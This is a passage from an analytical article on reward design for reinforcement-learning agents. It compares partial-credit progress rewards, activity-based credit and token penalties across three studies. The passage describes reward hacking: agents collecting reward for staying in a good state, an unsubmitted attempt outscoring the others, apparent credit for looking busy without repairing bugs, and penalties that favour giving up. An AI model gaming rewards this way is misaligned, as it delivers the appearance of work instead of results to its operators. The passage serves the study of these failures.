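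They also recognise that the progress term's weight of 0.25 cancels in an all-fail group if the program divides by the spread of the rewards. Their main formula does this, but their description of the training program mentions only subtracting the average. They cite work by Yu Wang in which agents trained with GRPO collapsed when such a term did not match the task, and argue that their own term is safe because it measures exact progress. It must also pass several tests, including 14 attempts to cheat it, all of which must score zero.

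An exact measure of progress can still leave out something the operator needs. In one group of eight warehouse attempts by the trained 27-billion-parameter model, two submitted incomplete work and five ran out of tokens. The eighth built a complete warehouse but never submitted it, so it failed too. It still had the highest progress score in the group, and therefore the highest total reward, although the operator would have received nothing. When a group includes an attempt that submits complete work, that attempt earns a full point more, so the highest reward goes to work the operator receives.

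As a control, Hu and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with only the terminal reward. They tested each version five times on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, which also awards partial scores. In another version, the reward at every turn was the potential itself instead of the change in potential.

| Training | Mean score | Attempts passed | Tasks passed in five tries | GPU-hours per training step |
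|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | – |
| Terminal reward alone | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| Change in potential | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |
| Potential at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |

The rise from 6% to 11% is one extra task out of 18, and the rise from 6% to 7% is about one extra success in 90 attempts. Each version was trained only once, so chance could explain both. Hu and colleagues argue that any harm from the changed objective would appear in these pass rates, but the differences are too small to show either harm or benefit. The saving in computing time is clearer. Partial credit cut GPU-hours per step by 46%, because the program replaces groups whose rewards are all the same and had far fewer of them to replace.

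Giving the agent the potential as reward at every turn resembles the track bonus, because the agent collects reward for staying in a good state. An agent that held its workspace at 0.8 for 30 turns would collect 24 points, compared with 1 for a pass. Hu and colleagues credited each turn only with its own reward, so rewards did not add up across turns, but earlier turns also got no credit for an eventual submission. Attempts became longer and more of them ran out of tokens before submitting, though the mean score of 0.29 did not reflect these changes.

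The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, improved more. Training raised its share of passed attempts on the 18 tasks from 12% to 16%, and the number of tasks it passed at least once in five tries from three to five. GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, also passed five tasks, but it passed 28% of its attempts. On three versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, training raised the 27-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 9% to 14%, from 4% to 10% and from 76.4% to 79.4%. These results compare the model before and after training, so they do not separate the effect of the reward from that of the new practice tasks.

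### Credit for looking busy

Progress scores of this kind require a known correct answer for every stage. Without one, designers tend to reward visible activity. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a series of runs in which rewarding activity appears to have gone wrong. The agent, a 14-billion-parameter model, had to repair real bugs described in issue reports from about 280 software projects by issuing commands in a sealed environment. The reward was 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise.

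In the first run, the model's output shrank to about four tokens within 30 training steps. Verma stabilised training over five further versions. The fourth version added credit for the length of the output, the number of commands, the text those commands produced and the changes to files. This gave failed attempts different rewards, so the model could learn from them. The last version ran for 146 steps without collapsing, but at the end only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model was solving no new bugs.

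Verma's explanation is that the extra credit "pointed at activity rather than repair", and that the agent responded with more edits and test runs. The failure rate makes this plausible. Passing one test is easier than completing a repair, so at least 95% of attempts failed. At that rate, at least two-thirds of groups of eight would contain no repair, and standard GRPO would rank the attempts in those groups entirely by their activity.

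The published figures do not show that this happened. Verma gives no counts of edits or test runs for the software-repair runs. The average reward also fell slightly, from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at step 146, when it should have risen if the agent was learning to collect activity credit. The activity may have levelled off before step 16, or the agent may have failed to learn. Verma also lists other causes, including a model too weak for the task and too few bugs to train on.

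The book presents the series as one change per version, but the last version changed the learning rate and its schedule, the strength of two stabilising terms and the number of turns allowed. Each version also seems to have been run only once. The runs are therefore weak evidence about which term caused the failure, but they are a useful warning from one practitioner, and few papers publish details of their failures.

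Verma recommends adding secondary reward terms only when the answer is correct. This keeps attempts from being ranked by activity when the whole group fails, but the agent then learns nothing from that group. For the software repairs, Verma proposes replacing the reward with guidance from a stronger model, whose output the agent learns to match token by token on its own attempts. The only reported test of this method was on school mathematics, where it raised accuracy by about 1 point, a gain that was not statistically significant.

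### Charging for tokens and tool calls

Tokens and tool calls cost money, so the true reward can include a penalty for them. Even if the penalty reflects their correct price, dividing rewards by their spread can change what the agent learns.

Suppose a completed task is worth 1 and every 10,000 tokens used subtracts 0.01. On a hard task, an agent can work for 60,000 tokens with a 5% chance of passing, or give up after 20,000 tokens with no chance of passing. Continuing subtracts another 0.04 for tokens but adds 0.05 in expected value from passing, so it is better by 0.01.

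In a group where four attempts persist and four give up, the figures are the average advantage of the attempts that persist minus the average advantage of those that give up.

| Outcome | Chance | Lead for persisting, divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| None passes | 81% | −2.0 |
| One passes | 17% | +0.65 |
| Two or more pass | 1% | About +1.1 |

On average, giving up scores about 1.5 higher than persisting, although the operator's prices favour persisting. This happens because the division gives a saving of 0.04 in a failed group more weight than a pass worth 1 in another group. Without the division, persisting scores 0.01 higher on average.

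Penalising only successful attempts for token use would remove the incentive to give up, while still favouring shorter solutions when several attempts pass. But the agent would then lose no more reward for a failure of 60,000 tokens than for one of 20,000, so the operator also needs a limit on tokens or tool calls. Hu and colleagues set limits of 65,536 tokens and 64 tool calls, but within those limits a short route and a long one to the same files earn the same reward.

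None of the three studies compares its rewards by the tokens or tool calls that the trained agents use.

| Study | What the partial credit pays for | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Rules the final plan satisfies | Success, separate rule scores, accuracy on other tasks |
| Hu and colleagues | Correct stages in the agent's files | Pass rates, partial scores, computing time for training |
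| Verma | Output length, commands, changes to files | Tests passed, average reward, stability of training |

The omission matters most when pass rates are low, because the operator also pays for failed attempts. Dividing the average tokens per attempt by the pass rate gives the tokens used per completed task. When Hu and colleagues raised the larger model's pass rate from 12% to 16%, each attempt could use up to a third more tokens before the tokens per completed task increased. If training made attempts 50% longer, the agent would use about 12% more tokens per completed task.
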